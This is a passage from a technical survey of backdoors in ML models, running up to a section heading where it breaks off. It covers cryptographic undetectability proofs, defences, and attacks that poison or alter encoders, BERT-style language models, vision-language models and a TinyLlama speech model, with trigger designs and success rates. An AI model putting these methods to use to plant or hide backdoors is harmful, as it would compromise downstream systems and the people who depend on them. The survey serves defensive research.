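so the model gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$. This is a different power from the loan company's. The attacker cannot choose the answer, but can find a very different input that the model treats as the same. Without $z$, finding even one such pair is as hard as the lattice problems above. In a test with $m=10$ and $n=100$, the secret vector gave an $Az$ of length $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03. (With so small an $Az$, the theorem no longer guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable, although the researchers think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail.)

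No test of any kind can have an advantage much above $\sqrt{m/n}$. This is small if $A$ compresses its input a great deal, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A simple test comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of all the entries of $A$, because planting the backdoor lowers the expected total from $mn$ to about $mn-m$. The total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2mn}$, so the AUROC of this test is roughly

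$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a matrix of the size they used in a demonstration on pictures of clothing, with $m=256$ and $n=784$, this comes to about 61%. To bring it down to 51%, $n$ would have to be about 400 times $m$.

The theorem also requires that $g$ never shrink or stretch distances too much. This excludes an ordinary classifier, which compresses its features into a few class scores, so the demonstration used a model that outputs feature vectors.

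Bogdanov and colleagues also describe backdoors for models closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives one for pretrained image classifiers and proves that efficient tests cannot detect it if finding a sparse pattern in high-dimensional data is hard. Another 2026 paper, by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, hides the backdoor in a classifier's internal features and reports that it withstood several defences.

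In 2024, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues published a white-box backdoor construction for language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that no one can tell from its code which of several equivalent programs it came from. This kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The proof also compares the backdoored model with "honest" models that, unlike ordinary language models, contain obfuscated programs.

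### Derivation: from one component to a composed system

All these theorems concern single models. The following derivation extends them to systems of several components. Let $f$ be an honestly made encoder, $\hat f$ one with an undetectable backdoor, and $g$ a classifier that runs efficiently. Suppose an efficient test $T$ could tell $g(f(x))$ from $g(\hat f(x))$ with advantage $\delta$. Anyone could then test an unknown encoder $e$ by attaching $g$ to it and running $T$ on the result:

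$$T'(e)=T(g\circ e).$$

$T'$ is efficient, and its advantage on encoders is exactly $\delta$. Since the backdoor in $\hat f$ is undetectable, $\delta$ must be negligible.

In practice, the developer usually trains $g$ on the encoder's outputs, so a backdoored encoder leads to a different classifier. The argument still works because $T'$ can also train a classifier on the outputs of $e$, using the developer's method and data, then attach it to $e$ and run $T$ on the result. This requires only queries to $e$, so the argument covers black-box tests as well. If the developer also fine-tunes the encoder, $T'$ needs the encoder's weights, and only the white-box version of the argument works. That version also covers merged adapters, because $T'$ can do the merging. Bogdanov and colleagues use the same reasoning in their theorem, where $g$ may be the result of any efficient training on the outputs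 of $A$.

The argument also limits how well anyone can find the compromised part. Suppose a system has $k$ components, an attacker has altered one of them at random, and each possible alteration is undetectable in the sense above. A test names one component as the suspect. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it names component $i$ when the whole system is clean. When component $i$ really is compromised, this probability can rise only by some negligible amount $\nu$, because otherwise the test would detect the alteration. The chance of naming the right component is therefore at most

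$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i+\nu)\le\frac{1}{k}+\nu,$$

which is no better than guessing.

The proof's main limitation is that its definition gives the tester no triggered inputs. With one, the tester might see at once that $\hat f$ produces a strange feature vector. The proof also doesn't show that the attack succeeds on the full system, where other components may ignore or damage the trigger. For example, resizing or compressing a photo will probably destroy a signature hidden in the lowest-order bits, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger harder to destroy. Off-target changes also remain possible.

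The proof also assumes that the tester can build the rest of the system without the attacker's secrets. If one attacker supplies both the encoder and the classifier, the classifier may contain part of the key, in which case the tester cannot build $T'$. "Undetectable" means that $\hat f$ looks like a typical product of honest training. If $\hat f$ is an altered copy of a published encoder, a developer who has the original can detect the change by comparing the two files.

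### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. Nearby inputs then get similar outputs, so a trigger much smaller than the noise has little effect. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger.

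The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the model far from the input. Its simplest method applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. For an input $x^*$, the method picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, chosen so that each point, taken by itself, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its answers at both points are probably good, and extending the line through those answers gives an estimate at $x^*$. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad estimate. The attacker may have chosen $x^*$ but cannot predict which points the method will query.

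The method assumes nothing about the suspect model except good average accuracy, which the defender can check with a random sample. But it makes strong assumptions about the task, including that the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region. Errors also grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. With 1,000 variables, guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 of the truth requires a model that is within 0.000005 on most inputs. A refined version reduces this growth when the noise in the true answers is harmless. Other versions handle polynomials and functions such as shallow decision trees, but none of the versions covers photographs or text.

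If someone extended the method to such tasks, it would suit composed systems well. It needs only inputs and outputs, so a developer could apply it to the whole system without knowing which component to suspect. It would be harder to apply to an encoder alone, because a photo has no independently correct feature vector.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who watches a running system has an advantage over one who inspects it beforehand, because the trigger must eventually appear. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

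1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ from a known class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or the backdoored function with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

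With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if, and only if, $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender trains many replacement functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers, lets them vote on the input, and flags the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function. This works because most of the samples miss the backdoor if it is rare enough.

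A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to defend against in this setting, although it is harder to find with a test set. But for a class with a VC dimension of one million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million for the defender to benefit.

An efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only needs to check whether the input ends at an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. An attacker can then obfuscate the circuit so that no efficient defender can detect the exception for $x^*$, even when given $x^*$.

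The positive results require a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose it freely would find it too easy to hide a backdoor. A supplier who plants a backdoor normally chooses the trigger, so these results don't transfer directly to the supplier threat model.

### Backdoors made by ordinary training

Most known attacks poison training data or fine-tune a model, and nobody has proved that the resulting backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning probably does not meet their standard for white-box undetectability, because existing defences can find statistical traces of it. Xu and Koffas also found traces in the weights of backdoored image classifiers, which supports this view. The theorems show that some backdoors evade every efficient test, but they do not imply that a particular poisoned encoder would evade even a simple one. A detector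 that catches every published attack might still miss a backdoor built with cryptography.

### Applying the theorems to a real pipeline

The black-box theorem applies to any model that the developer can reach only through a web interface. If the model's inputs have room for a signature, no set of test questions can certify that it has no backdoor. The interface also hides the code that would reveal the signature check.

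The proofs for random features and for frozen first layers do not cover most downloaded encoders, retrievers and adapters, because gradient descent has adjusted their weights throughout. Inspecting those weights might therefore reveal a backdoor, but only experiments can show how well this works. None of the theorems gives the probability that a supplier has planted a backdoor.

A developer can also use evidence that the definition of undetectability leaves out, such as a published original to compare with, or a training run that is repeatable with the same random numbers. The most useful evidence would be an input that made the system misbehave. The developer could rerun the system on that input, replacing one component at a time with a version from another supplier, to see which replacement makes the fault disappear.

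## Experiments that reuse a backdoored pretrained model in clean systems

In the 2017 attacks on medical systems, the attacker had some of the developer's training data. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker none of it. Their attacker has a clean pretrained encoder, one input for the finished system to misclassify, and one example of the class the attacker wants it assigned to. The attacker does not know which classifier the developer will attach or what training data the developer will use.

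### An altered encoder in four systems

Ji and colleagues built four systems around published networks. One sorts photos of skin lesions into three disease groups, one recognises spoken digits, one identifies faces, and one steers a car using images from three cameras. The trigger in each trial was a single input, such as one patient's photo, and slightly noisy copies of it. The researchers altered the encoder to make the system fail on that input, attached a new classifier, and trained both parts on clean data.

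| System | Attack success rate | Clean gap on the encoder's original task (points) | Clean gap on the developer's task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 98% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Speech recognition | 96% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Face recognition | 97% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For speech, Ji and colleagues emphasise that the accuracies differ by less than 0.2%, but that gap is on the encoder's original training data. A developer would care more about the 0.6-point gap on the new task. The test sets were also small. The skin lesion set had about 650 photos, so a gap of 0.3 points amounts to two photos.

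The steering system outputs an angle, so its errors vary in size. The altered system's squared error was 0.22 on triggered scenes, compared with an average of 0.018 for the unaltered system. On other scenes, the alteration changed the average squared error by 0.0035. This is about a fifth of the unaltered system's error, though Ji and colleagues consider it small.

To see whether the attack depends on the classifier, the researchers attached three other classifier designs to the skin cancer encoders. The attack succeeded 99%, 94% and 80% of the time, and 73% of the altered encoders worked with all three designs, compared with 78% for speech. The researchers argue that the attack carries over because most classifiers attached to an encoder are simple and almost linear, so a change that moves an input's features towards another class will usually move the classifier's answer the same way. The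 lowest rate, 80%, came from a design with an extra convolutional layer, which is more able to treat the features differently.

### Why few weights need to change

As in the 2017 attacks, the attacker changes only weights that matter much more for the trigger than for other inputs. Here, the attacker uses the example from the target class as a substitute for all the inputs they cannot see. In the best-performing setting, a weight had to rank in the top 5% of its layer for the wanted effect and in the bottom 5% for the unwanted one. If the two rankings were unrelated, about one weight in 400 would qualify.

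Ji and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the complexity of modern networks, which have so many adjustable weights that they can memorise one odd case without disturbing the rest. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose one unit in a network computes $w\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of $d$ numbers that arrives from the layer below. To raise the unit's value by $s$ for the trigger input $t$, the attacker can add

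$$\delta=\frac{s\,h(t)}{\|h(t)\|^2}$$

to the weights $w$. For any other input $x$ with $\|h(x)\|=\|h(t)\|$, the value then changes by $s\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $h(x)$ and $h(t)$. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. If $d$ is 4,096, an unrelated input receives only about 1/64 of the change.

Real features are not random, and the change would affect a photo of a similar lesion more. But when the researchers compared ten speech recordings, the features most important for one were mostly unimportant for the others. This helps explain why the attacker can leave most weights unchanged.

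They also tested the explanation by removing a quarter or half of the filters in the face encoder and retraining it. Attack success was 28% higher with the full network than with the half-size one, and the accuracy of the attacked system was 13.3% higher. Their explanation predicts both increases, but the accuracy increase is weak evidence for it because a network that has lost half its filters is probably worse at recognising faces even without an attack.

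They also found that when a skin cancer encoder held ten triggers instead of one, the clean gap grew from 0.3 to 1.2 points, and all ten triggers worked in 90% of trials. The wider gap fits the calculation above, in which each additional trigger adds a small disturbance to every other input.

The explanation only covers attackers who need the system to fail on a few particular inputs. A sticker that works on any photo is harder to achieve, because the encoder has to override whatever else the photo shows. Later attacks do this by retraining much more of the encoder.

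### Backdoors for a class that does not exist yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, studied what they call a latent backdoor, which targets a class that the published model doesn't have. Their trigger is a small square in the corner of the image. For example, the attacker takes a model that recognises celebrities and temporarily teaches it to recognise a certain politician. The attacker then adjusts the inner layers until any face with the trigger produces nearly the same features as the politician's photos, and puts back the original output layer, which has no label for the politician. A developer who later trains a new output layer to recognise politicians unknowingly completes the backdoor.

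They argue that no test of the published model can reveal the backdoor, because the model lacks the target label. This is true of methods that search for a trigger label by label. But the trigger still changes the model's internal features, so someone who had the trigger would probably see its effect on the existing labels.

| Developer's task | Attack success rate | Accuracy with the clean original | Accuracy with the backdoored original |
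|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| US road signs | 100% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

Yao and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks, but for faces the error rate on clean photos rose from 2.6% to 8.2%. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might well have rejected this model.

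The attacker needs few pictures of the target. With only one, the attack succeeded on 92.4% of triggered inputs for faces, but on only 46.6% for digits, where the network was much smaller. The pictures can come from an unrelated source. Smartphone photos of real stop signs were enough for a 100% success rate on a road-sign model that the researchers trained on a public dataset. An attacker who doesn't know which politician to target can plant several backdoors at once, although success fell from nearly 100% with three targets to 60% with nine.

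### One encoder, several classifiers

A latent backdoor needs a model with labelled classes for its retraining. By 2021, many developers were using encoders that had learned from unlabelled images, a method called self-supervised learning. *BadEncoder*, whose trigger gives every image nearly the same vector as a reference picture, was an attack on encoders of this kind. If $f$ is the clean encoder, $\hat f$ the altered one, $r$ the reference picture and $x^*$ a triggered image, the attacker trains $\hat f$ so that three approximations hold:

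$$\hat f(x^*)\approx\hat f(r),\qquad \hat f(r)\approx f(r),\qquad \hat f(x)\approx f(x)\ \text{ for clean images } x.$$

The last one is meant to keep the clean performance gap small, but the attack also depends on it. Without it, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 50.1% and the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.1%. The damaged system no longer classified the reference picture correctly, so matching that picture's vector did not help the attacker.

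With two small encoders and three classification tasks for each, the attack succeeded on 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images rose for the house-number task, and no other classifier lost more than 0.7 points, whether or not it was the attacker's target. One encoder could also carry three triggers for three different tasks, each with a success rate above 93%. The attack also worked on larger published encoders, including a Google encoder and OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

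CLIP can also classify images without a trained classifier, by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a truck". With this method, altering the image encoder lowered accuracy on one set of 8,000 clean images by 1.8 points, from 94.6% to 92.8%, compared with 0.4 points when a trained classifier was used. A classifier trained on the altered encoder's vectors can adapt to small shifts in them, but the phrases' vectors come from CLIP's unaltered text encoder and don't change.

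### False perceptions in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures using an encoder, which turns each picture into vectors, and a language model, which uses those vectors and the question to produce an answer. Developers often use a downloaded encoder unchanged. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, Liu and Zhang (2025) demonstrated BadVision, an attack that alters only the encoder so that the vectors of any picture with the trigger added resemble those of a picture the attacker has chosen.

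In one example, the attacker chose the Mona Lisa, and the system described a triggered photo of a bus as a painting of a woman with a beautiful smile in a museum. The language model was working correctly, since this reasonably describes the vectors it received. It would also answer further questions consistently with the false picture. In another example, the attacker chose a picture of a clear, tree-lined road, and the system advised a driver approaching a red light to keep going.

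The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker first searches for a pattern that already moves the clean encoder's output towards that of the chosen picture, then trains the encoder to move it the rest of the way. This requires smaller changes to the encoder than a pattern picked in advance would. The attacker also trains the encoder to respond normally to other faint patterns, which helps it evade a detector that looks for oversensitive encoders.

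Liu and Zhang tested two encoders, a version of CLIP used in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 and EVA, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images and is used in MiniGPT-4. When asked to describe triggered pictures from five collections, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 mentioned the main subject of the attacker's picture 98% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also used eight benchmarks: three for captioning, two for answering questions about pictures, and three versions of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in a picture. Higher scores are better. The table averages the three POPE scores.

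| Benchmark | LLaVA, clean encoder | LLaVA, backdoored, clean pictures | LLaVA, backdoored, triggered pictures | MiniGPT-4, clean encoder | MiniGPT-4, backdoored, clean pictures | MiniGPT-4, backdoored, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 6.0 |
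| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| POPE objects | 85.4 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 60.3 |

On clean pictures, LLaVA hardly got worse at answering questions, but its caption scores fell by 4 to 5 points. Liu and Zhang report an average loss of 1.4 points and say that BadVision has "nearly no effect" on clean performance. The average loss across their eight scores is 1.8 points, which obscures the larger drop in caption scores. They also report that the trigger causes an average relative error of 77.6%, but their scores for LLaVA imply about 86%.

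LLaVA's remaining 35% accuracy on questions about triggered pictures is a poor measure of how much it can still recognize, because more than a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers. It got 54% of those right, which is close to chance, and about 15% of the open questions. MiniGPT-4's scores are harder to interpret because it answered questions poorly even with a clean encoder. With the trigger, its VQAv2 score was only 1.2 points below the clean system's.

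The same encoder also worked in the version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The attack again succeeded every time, without further backdoor training. But a backdoor may work with one kind of downstream component and fail with another. When Liu and Zhang adapted the white-square trigger of *BadEncoder* to CLIP in LLaVA, the attack succeeded in only about 2% of cases and cut the caption score on clean COCO pictures from 91.2 to 3.5. In the original experiments with CLIP, a classifier used a single short vector for each image. LLaVA reads a much more detailed output, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, and the attacker has to control all of it.

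The white square did work on EVA. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP has too little capacity to both learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities. This would agree with Ji and colleagues' 2018 explanation, although the two encoders also learned in different ways.

BadVision is well hidden until the trigger appears, but then a person who sees both the bus and the caption about a painting will notice the mistake at once. The attack is more dangerous in systems that act on images without human review. Liu and Zhang also warn that ordinary changes to an image as it spreads online may destroy the faint trigger pattern, so their success rates apply to images that reach the encoder intact.

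### Side effects on unrelated tasks

*BadEncoder* used clean images to compare accuracy on tasks outside the attacker's plan. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues tested what the trigger does to such tasks. They planted backdoors in four language models, BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, by replacing the first word of some training texts with "Trump", "Twitter" or "Bolshevik" and changing the labels. In one set of experiments, the backdoor task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They then removed each model's output layer, kept the rest fixed, and trained new output layers for other tasks on clean texts.

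On the film reviews without the trigger, the backdoors lowered BERT's accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 92.71% with no backdoor, 92.04% when the trigger "Trump" was meant to produce the label "positive", and 91.57% when it was meant to produce "negative". The attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with either target label.

One unrelated task was to sort encyclopedia descriptions into 14 categories, such as company, athlete, plant and film. With the "negative" backdoor, BERT labelled 6.09% of clean texts "Animal", but 99.88% when "Trump" replaced the first word. With the "positive" backdoor, it labelled 19.24% of clean texts "Album", and 80.84% when the same word was inserted that way.

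The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the labels of triggered texts ($P$) with those of clean ones ($Q$). Here "Animal" contributes nearly all of it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\approx 0.9988\,\ln\frac{0.9988}{0.0609}\approx 2.79.$$

If every triggered text had received this label, the divergence would have been 2.80.

The likely cause is that the backdoor erases most of what the model knows about a triggered text. The attacker's training rewards the model for treating all such texts as negative reviews, and gives it little reason to preserve anything else about them. If all triggered texts end up near the same vector, as the stickered photos did in the photo app, a new output layer gives nearly all of them the same label. Which label it is depends on where that vector happens to fall among the new categories. When Zhang and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors in two dimensions, the triggered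 texts did form separate clusters. (Such plots distort distances, so they are only rough evidence.)

The resulting label is sometimes clearly related to the backdoor's target label. When the backdoor made the model label news stories "Business", BERT later classified triggered descriptions as "Company", and when the target was "Sports", it classified them as "Athlete". But a backdoor for "Sci/Tech" again led to "Animal", so Zhang and colleagues reject similarity of meaning as the root cause.

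Side effects were common but not universal. Across ten further tasks, BART's divergence was below 0.05 on eight with the "positive" backdoor, but usually much larger with the "negative" one. The divergences also include any effect the word "Trump" would have on a clean model. That effect can hardly explain 99.88% of texts becoming "Animal", but it makes small divergences hard to interpret.

The problem was milder with images. A backdoored classifier of everyday objects, fitted with a new output layer to recognize house numbers, labeled 42.9% of triggered images as a 9, compared with 4.2% of clean images.

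An attacker can reduce these side effects by training the model on several other tasks at the same time, using triggered texts with correct labels, so it learns to ignore the trigger outside the attacker's task. Zhang and colleagues used four extra tasks and tested the models on ten others. For the film-review backdoors, most divergences fell from above 0.5 to below 0.1, and the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than a point, but one version of GPT-2 lost 4.4 points. The method was less reliable for news-classification backdoors, where a few divergences stayed above 0.5.

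The trigger determines how much these side effects help a defender. "Trump" is a common word in news, so users of an unrelated product could come across the errors by accident. They would see nothing unusual if the trigger never occurred in ordinary text.

### What later training removes

Many developers continue to train a downloaded model on their own data. This training does not directly oppose a backdoor, because clean data contains no examples of the trigger doing harm. It can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of changing the weights for other reasons. The results vary widely:

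| Backdoor | Later training on clean data | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, skin cancer encoder | The whole system, until its accuracy levelled off | About 96% |
| Yao and colleagues, faces, backdoor in layer 14 of 16 | The last two layers | 100% |
| The same | Any layer before the 14th | 0% |
| Liu and Zhang, CLIP encoder | The encoder, on 30,000 photos for three passes | About 94% |

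The 2018 and 2019 results are hard to reconcile because both studies attacked a 16-layer face-recognition network. The 2018 attack still succeeded 97% of the time after the whole system had trained on clean photos, while the 2019 latent backdoor disappeared as soon as training reached an earlier layer. The kind of trigger may matter, since the 2018 attack changed how the network processed a single photo and the 2019 attack had to work on any face. The studies also used different amounts of training data.

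In the speech system, Ji and colleagues found that changing the middle layers worked best for the attacker. Changes close to the input damaged clean accuracy, while later training easily erased changes close to the output.

A developer could train every layer as a precaution, but this takes much more data. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, accuracy on clean faces fell as more layers were trained on the same photos. Cruder methods also reduce accuracy. When random noise added to the weights of the skin cancer encoder had lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, attack success was still 88%. A published method for removing backdoors from language models, tested by Zhang and colleagues, nearly eliminated the side effects on three unrelated tasks. But it also reduced BERT's accuracy at sorting news into four topics from 92.1% to 26.5%, barely better than guessing.

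The most thorough option is to keep only the network's design and retrain it from scratch. This gives up the main benefit of a pretrained model, but it removes any backdoor that exists only in the weights. It does not remove an architectural backdoor, which is part of the design. An attacker creates one by adding an operation that responds strongly to a certain pattern in the image and carries this response through to the output, whatever the weights are.

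In experiments with photos of 12 celebrities, two kinds of backdoor in the weights had no effect after training from scratch. Networks with the architectural backdoor learned to recognise the celebrities with only a modest loss of accuracy, but adding the trigger cut their accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing. In a milder test, networks that had learned German road signs received further training on Belgian ones. This weakened the backdoors in the weights but did not affect the architectural one.

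The architectural backdoor in these experiments is less precise than the others, because it makes the network fail without steering it to an answer the attacker chose. It is also visible in the code that defines the network, although the added operation can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know what to look for.

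## Experiments that poison or freeze one component at a time

Most of the attacks on reused models altered an encoder and left the other components clean. They do not show whether a backdoor would work as well in another component, or whether one trustworthy component could stop it. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) investigates both questions with a system built from three components, each of which is poisoned, frozen or reused in turn.

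### The system and its trigger

The system is a speech language model that answers questions about a recording. It can transcribe the words and estimate the speaker's gender, age and emotion. An audio encoder, WavLM, turns the sound into feature vectors, and a small network, the connector, converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the question. The language model is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. Its own weights stay fixed and training updates only its LoRA adapters, so poisoning the language model here means poisoning the adapters.

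The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds. The researchers added it to 5% of the training recordings for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks. In those recordings, they replaced the correct answer for the task under attack with the sentence "This is a malicious sentence", the emotion "angry", the gender "female" or the age 25. The click was as loud as the speech, so a listener would hear it but might assume that someone was typing.

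A single click was enough for three of the tasks. For transcription, the click had to recur every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, because it affects only the part of the transcript near it. In the emotion task, repeating the click lowered attack success by about 10 points.

When all three components were trained on poisoned data, the attack success rate was 99.2% for transcription, 93.7% for emotion, 94.4% for gender and 94.2% for age. The attack also worked with three other encoders, but with one of them, wav2vec 2.0, it succeeded on only 51.8% of triggered recordings in the age task.

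### Poisoning, freezing and reusing

The researchers then ran three sets of experiments on transcription and emotion. To test whether one clean component could protect the system, they froze a component taken from a clean system and trained the other two on poisoned data. To test whether one component could carry the backdoor alone, they froze two clean components and poisoned only the third. Finally, to imitate a developer who downloads a compromised component, they froze one component from the fully poisoned system and trained the other two on clean data.

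The table gives the results. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so lower is better.

| Condition | Transcription: attack success | Transcription: clean word error rate | Emotion: attack success | Emotion: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean system | – | 2.5% | – | 61.2% |
| All three poisoned | 99.2% | 2.1% | 93.7% | 64.2% |
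| Only the encoder clean | 91.0% | 1.6% | 91.0% | 70.6% |
| Only the connector clean | 98.7% | 1.6% | 96.3% | 46.4% |
| Only the language model clean | 97.2% | 2.2% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| Only the encoder poisoned | 95.9% | 2.4% | 90.1% | 62.2% |
| Only the connector poisoned | 59.0% | 2.2% | 85.3% | 56.5% |
| Only the language model poisoned | 0.0% | 1.1% | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| Poisoned encoder reused | 0.0% | 1.8% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
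| Poisoned connector reused | 0.0% | 2.9% | 19.1% | 69.2% |
| Poisoned language model reused | 0.0% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 53.1% |

The attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time when one component was kept clean, so including one trusted, frozen component gives little protection to a developer who trains on poisoned data.

Only the encoder could carry the backdoor almost unaided in both tasks. In transcription, a poisoned connector and language model together reached 91.0% with a clean encoder, so the clean encoder must pass on enough of the click for them to use. When the connector was clean too, the attack never succeeded, apparently because the clean connector removes whatever the language model would need.

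Reusing a poisoned component never carried over the transcription backdoor. In the emotion task, the reused connector and language model produced "angry" little more often than a clean system, which wrongly gives that answer about 13.8% of the time. The reused encoder still produced "angry" for 63.5% of triggered recordings. An earlier version of the paper gave 99.9% for this condition, with the same clean accuracy, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though both figures are far above 13.8%.

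### Why the transcription backdoor disappeared

Fortier and colleagues traced the signal through the system with the reused encoder by comparing the vectors for each recording with and without the click. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the transcription system, the connector trained on clean data erased the difference the click had made, but in the emotion system part of it remained.

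A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose the encoder describes a recording with three numbers, for the words, the click and the speaker's anger. A calm recording might be $h=(1,0,0)$. If the poisoned encoder gives the click a number of its own, the triggered version is $h^*=(1,1,0)$, and

$$\cos(h,h^*)=\frac{h\cdot h^*}{\|h\|\,\|h^*\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71.$$

A connector trained on clean speech doesn't need the second number. If it passes on only the first and third, the clean and triggered versions both become $(1,0)$ and their similarity rises to 1. But if the encoder represents the click as anger, the triggered version is $(1,0,1)$. The connector must pass on anger to work normally, so the similarity stays at 0.71 and the language model receives input indicating that the speaker is angry.

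The example is simpler than real feature vectors, but it fits the results. Clean training teaches the new components to give ordinary answers like "angry", but never to replace a whole transcript with one odd sentence.

A poisoned encoder hijacked 95.9% of transcripts when it was tested with the same connector and language model it had been attached to while learning the backdoor. During that training, it could learn which signals made those particular components write the attacker's sentence. In the reuse experiment, a poisoned encoder hijacked no transcripts. That experiment is a better model of a supply-chain attack, because a supplier normally has no access to the developer's connector.

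The reuse experiment may still underestimate what a supplier could do. Its encoder had learned the backdoor together with the other two components, so it may have relied on a signal that only the poisoned language model had learned to recognize. An encoder that learned the backdoor alone would have to produce features that clean components already turn into the attacker's sentence. The study did not attach new components to such an encoder, which would be a harder test. The image backdoors in *BadEncoder* survived a test of this kind.

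The earlier version of the paper also tested continued training of the reused encoder. Training its last 15 layers on clean recordings left the emotion attack at 95.4%, while training all 24 layers reduced it to 19.1%. This is strange because the attack had changed only those last 15 layers. The 19.1% and the accompanying clean accuracy also match the results for the reused connector to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error. Training on a second collection of emotional speech removed the backdoor in both cases, but accuracy on the original collection fell to 21–23%.

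### Was the backdoor stealthy?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the attack that poisoned all components preserved stealth in all settings. In an earlier version of their paper, they conclude much the same about the experiments on single components and attribute the differences in clean scores to natural variability. That explanation is reasonable for transcription, where the word error rate stayed between 1.1% and 2.9%, compared with 2.5% for the clean system.

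That is harder to accept for emotion recognition, where clean accuracy ranged from 46.4% to 70.6%, against a baseline of 61.2%. The test set was a tenth of a collection in which 91 actors say 12 sentences in six emotions, so it probably had about 650 recordings. At that size, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy score is about 4 points, much less than the 15-point drop in the worst condition.

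Randomness in training, or the freezing of components, may explain the rest of the drop. A fair test would train several clean systems with the same components frozen and compare each poisoned system with its clean counterpart. Without that comparison, the experiment can't rule out the backdoor as the cause. If the drop is noise, the experiment is too noisy to show that the backdoor does no harm.

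The conditions also differ in how easily a developer could have noticed the problem. When only the connector was clean, the trigger worked 96.3% of the time, but a developer who expected about 61% accuracy would probably have investigated a score of 46.4%. The attack through the reused encoder worked less often but was much harder to notice, because the system was more accurate on clean recordings than the baseline.

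Fortier and colleagues also require a system with a backdoor in one task to keep answering correctly on the others, but they report scores only for the task under attack. Their results therefore don't show how much the backdoor changes performance on the other tasks.

There is some reason to expect the click to have little effect on the other tasks, because the poisoned training recordings had a false answer for one task and apparently kept the correct answers for the others. This would have trained the system to ignore the click on those other tasks. In *The Ripple Effect*, a similar kind of training removed most side effects from backdoored text models. The researchers could have tested whether this holds for the speech system by scoring all its answers on triggered recordings.

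### A clustering test that found gender

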